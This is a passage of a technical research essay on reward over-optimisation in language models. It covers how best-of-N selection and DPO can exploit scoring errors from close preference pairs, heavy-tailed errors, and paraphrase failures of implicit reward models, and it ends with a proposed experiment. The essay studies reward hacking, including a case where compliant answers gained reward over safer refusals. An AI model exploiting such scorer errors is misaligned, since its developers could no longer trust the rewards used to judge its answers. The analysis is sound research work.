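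Suppose the hidden states of a close pair are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0)$. To separate them by one point, the model needs a weight of 10 on the second coordinate. A new answer whose second coordinate is 0.5 then gets 5 points from that coordinate alone. The developer wants this if the coordinate represents correctness, but if it represents politeness, or if the label was wrong, the model has learned to give very high scores for the wrong reason.

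Close pairs could produce the extreme scoring errors that best-of-N exploits. But the example describes the limit of long training, and developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data. The hidden states also change in normal training, so training can separate the hidden states of the two answers instead of increasing the weight.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

A language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, with its implicit reward as the score. Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with ordinary, explicit ones, training both from the same language models on the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden state for the whole answer, and the implicit one from the probabilities of the individual tokens.

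In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed and the dispreferred ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" can make "Sure" less likely, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 30% and "No" 20%. With the hidden state frozen, a DPO step that prefers "Yes" to "No" raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "No" by the same amount and leaves that of "Sure" unchanged. Because "Yes" started out more likely than "No", the softmax denominator grows, so "Sure" loses probability and its implicit reward falls.

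In this simple case, a paraphrase of "No" would lose just as much, so the ranking of the two paraphrases would not change. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen one-token answers stays at 50% under these conditions. Accuracy in the experiment was much lower, at 2%. Their formula for longer answers allows accuracy this low, because a training step can lower the reward of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one and raise the reward of those similar to the dispreferred one.

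They also trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
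| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but after training on UltraFeedback they did better when the subject changed. Liu and colleagues found an apparently contrary result when they trained implicit and explicit models on each of four datasets and compared them on RM-Bench. The implicit models, trained with DPO, scored higher in every comparison, at 57.5% to 62.1% against 52.2% to 60.1% for the explicit models. A change of subject may explain this, because much of RM-Bench is mathematics, code and safety, while datasets such as Chatbot Arena consist largely of general conversation.

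### How close the top candidates are

The second premise is that best-of-N has to separate closer and closer candidates as N grows. For example, if scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between the top two is 1.13 standard deviations at N = 2, 0.48 at N = 16 and 0.36 at N = 100. If one standard deviation equals one point of Bradley–Terry reward, these gaps correspond to predicted preferences of 76%, 62% and 59% for the higher-scoring candidate.

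The result depends on the upper tail of the scores. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the top two is one standard deviation at every N. If they have a heavy tail, the gap grows with N, roughly as the cube root of N for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The second premise therefore fails in one of the cases where best-of-N does worst, when rare, very large errors determine which sample wins and the top score is far above the next.

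Even where the premise holds, it concerns closeness in score. The top two candidates need not be close in wording or in true quality.

### Which errors lower quality

Confusing candidates that really are close in quality does little harm. Suppose quality is normally distributed and a scorer always ranks the ten best of 100 answers above the rest, but orders those ten at random. The selected answer is on average 1.73 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 2.51 for a perfect scorer. A perfect scorer would reach 1.73 with about 15 samples, so the confusion wastes most of the 100 samples, but the selected answer is still well above average.

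Small systematic errors also do limited harm. If the scorer never overrates or underrates an answer by more than $b$, the selected answer can be at most $2b$ worse than the best candidate. A half-point bias toward elaborate formatting could decide every choice between nearly equal answers, and the selected answer would still be at most one point worse than the best. For best-of-N to fall well below its peak, the scorer must overrate some bad answers enough to rank them above good ones.

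The third premise is therefore decisive. Drawing more samples never does harm if the error is independent and Gaussian, but it can if the error is heavy-tailed or largest for bad answers. For independent errors, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each value. If the curve falls more and more steeply, more samples should keep helping. If it is a straight line, performance should plateau, and if it flattens out, performance should eventually decline.

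Pairs of candidates that cause harm in best-of-N are thus close in score but far apart in quality. The sentences about Schrödinger's cat are such a pair, and they are also similar in wording. But best-of-N can fail in the same way on a polished wrong program and a plain correct one, which can have similar scores without sharing much text.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation comes mainly from scoring errors among the best answers. They model the proxy as a rearrangement of the answers' true ranking, and compare proxies that reverse the order of the best answers with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. They analyse reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but we can apply the same proxies to best-of-N. The table gives the selected answer's average percentile in true quality.

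| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.0% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 79.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Worst nine tenths in reverse order | 44.6% | 79.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% |

At N = 64, reversing the order of the best tenth of answers does more damage than reversing the order of all the rest. As N grows, quality peaks and then declines, but only to the 90th percentile, because the scorer still ranks every answer in the best tenth above every other answer. Reversing the better half would eventually bring quality down to the 50th percentile. Quality collapses only if the scorer's mistakes reach far down the true ranking, beyond confusing excellent answers with good ones.

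Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. The researchers then showed it pairs of answers and had it add criteria that separated them. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro or a wider set of strong models. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics with reinforcement learning.

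The table gives the rubrics' accuracy on pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, and the trained model's win rate against Qwen3-8B on medical and financial questions.

| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy, stronger model's answers | Accuracy, weaker model's answers | Win rate, medicine | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
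| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The rubrics were much less accurate on the stronger model's answers. The researchers counted ties as errors, and two strong answers often meet the same criteria, so an accuracy below 50% does not mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. In longer training runs, models trained on the unrefined rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on rubrics refined repeatedly with diverse pairs declined much later.

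GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, and this could have favoured its own rubrics. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, also rose, from 0.300 with the unrefined rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined.

This is good evidence that better discrimination between strong answers can delay over-optimisation, but weaker evidence about close pairs specifically. Refinement also improved accuracy on weak answers, and the last step raised the win rates although accuracy on strong answers fell slightly. A rubric is also a different kind of scorer from a reward model trained with a margin objective. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 answers from other models to the training data of a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward model did not guide the language model any better. They note that other researchers have succeeded with far more data.

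### Is displacement a form of reward hacking?

In the training argument, raising an answer's probability raises its implicit reward by definition. If DPO raises the probability of an unlabelled answer from 1% to 50% at $\beta=0.1$, the answer's implicit reward rises by $0.1\log 50$, or 0.39, whether the answer is good or bad.

We could call this reward hacking, because the implicit reward is the proxy in DPO and a bad answer has gained it. In the refusal experiment, compliant answers gained implicit reward and refusals lost it, even though the refusals were safer.

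But cause and effect are reversed compared with ordinary reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, an answer becomes more likely because the reward model gives it a high score, whereas under DPO, the unlabelled answer has a high implicit reward because it became more likely. The pair's loss does not include that answer's reward, so increasing the reward does not itself lower the loss. On this view, displacement is a failure of generalisation. Random damage to the model's weights would also give high implicit rewards to any bad answers it made more likely, but we would not call that reward hacking.

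In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with a margin objective to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but it never wrote a correct cycle itself. Training can therefore lower the loss without improving a language model's own answers, even when the implicit reward ranks the labelled answers correctly.

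The generalisation view seems more useful for DPO on its own, because it focuses on the answers missing from the data. The distinction disappears if a developer uses the DPO model as the scorer in best-of-N. The answers that gained probability then have high scores, so selection favours them, and a training failure on close pairs would cause reward hacking. The paraphrase experiment suggests how serious this could be, since that scorer would choose wrongly between almost any two paraphrased answers.

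### Training on the best and worst of N samples

Both arguments apply to a common way of making preference pairs. A developer samples N answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and labels the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred. If the reward model wrongly scores an answer highest, that answer is still labeled as preferred in the training data.

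As N grows, the score gap between the two answers in such a pair widens. With normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 2.3 standard deviations for N = 5 and 5.5 for N = 200. If close pairs were the main problem, larger N should help.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Mistral models with DPO on preference pairs drawn from 5 to 200 samples per prompt. As the number of samples increased, one model's AlpacaEval 2 results fluctuated without improving, and the other three models' results declined, in one case after a slight gain.

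They then built pairs from seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 combinations, producing 84 trained models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on pairs at +2 and +1 standard deviations gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.6%. Pairs at +2 and −2 gave 48.2%, about 3 percentage points more than pairs of the maximum and minimum.

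Pairs with similar scores thus taught the models little, but none of the 84 models did worse by this measure than its starting point. Training on the pairs with the largest score gaps gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting.

Their remedy still uses the best of all N answers as the preferred answer, but uses the worst of only five as the dispreferred answer. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, although the worst of five normal draws is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below it. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its top row comes from Meng and colleagues' original experiments.

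| Preference pairs | Samples per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 5 | 5 | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Best and worst of 400 | 400 | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Best of 400 and worst of 5 | 400 | 49.1% | 37.3% |

Changing only the dispreferred answer removed the decline. The preferred answers were still the highest-scoring of 400, so the scorer's errors about the top candidate were probably not the main cause of the decline. The gain from sampling 400 answers instead of five was small, given that it took 80 times as many.

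The right margin for such a pair also depends on N. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, train a model to imitate best-of-N so that users need only one sample. Best-of-N makes an answer at score quantile $u$ about $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely. The log of the ratio between the best and worst answers' probabilities should therefore change by $(N-1)(\log u_{\text{best}}-\log u_{\text{worst}})$, which averages

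$$(N-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}\right).$$

This value is 1 for N = 2, about 18 for N = 8 and about 298 for N = 64. The method uses it as the target of a squared loss like IPO's. A very wide margin is correct here because best-of-N almost never returns the worst answers. Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of only 1.2 from the original model, so a wide margin on these pairs does not in itself mean the model has drifted far.

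Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal compared, training tended to improve models more when the answers in each pair were closer in wording and log-probability. The gain from training had a correlation of −0.51 with the edit distance between the answers and −0.55 with the difference in their log-probabilities. These correlations do not prove that closeness helped, because the datasets also differed in which models wrote the answers.

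### An experiment on closeness alone

To isolate the cause, researchers would have to vary only the closeness of the training pairs and then measure the quality of the answers that best-of-N selects. To test closeness in wording, they could start with mathematics problems that each have many answers of known correctness, and pair correct answers with wrong ones. The training sets would have the same prompts, number of pairs, answer lengths and styles, and would differ only in how much text the two answers in each pair share.

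The researchers would train one reward model on each set, with the same starting model and loss, and use each one to select from the same stored candidates. If closeness in wording causes reward hacking, accuracy with the reward model trained on the closest pairs should peak at a smaller N and then fall further. But close pairs might instead make the reward model more reliable, because when two answers are nearly identical apart from an error, it has little except the error to learn from.

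The effect of closeness in quality needs a separate test because near-ties also have noisier labels. Researchers could train one scorer on near-ties and another on clear wins, first with ordinary labels and then with the share of wrong labels made equal. If the scorers differed only with ordinary labels, the cause would be label noise rather than closeness.

The same training sets could test the other argument. Researchers would run DPO on each set and measure how much probability moves to wrong answers outside the pairs. They would then run best-of-N on the trained models, using a correctness check to select answers. A perfect check cannot be hacked, so any loss of accuracy compared with the starting model would come from the answers the model writes. Selecting with the DPO model's implicit reward instead would show how much harm its scoring errors add.
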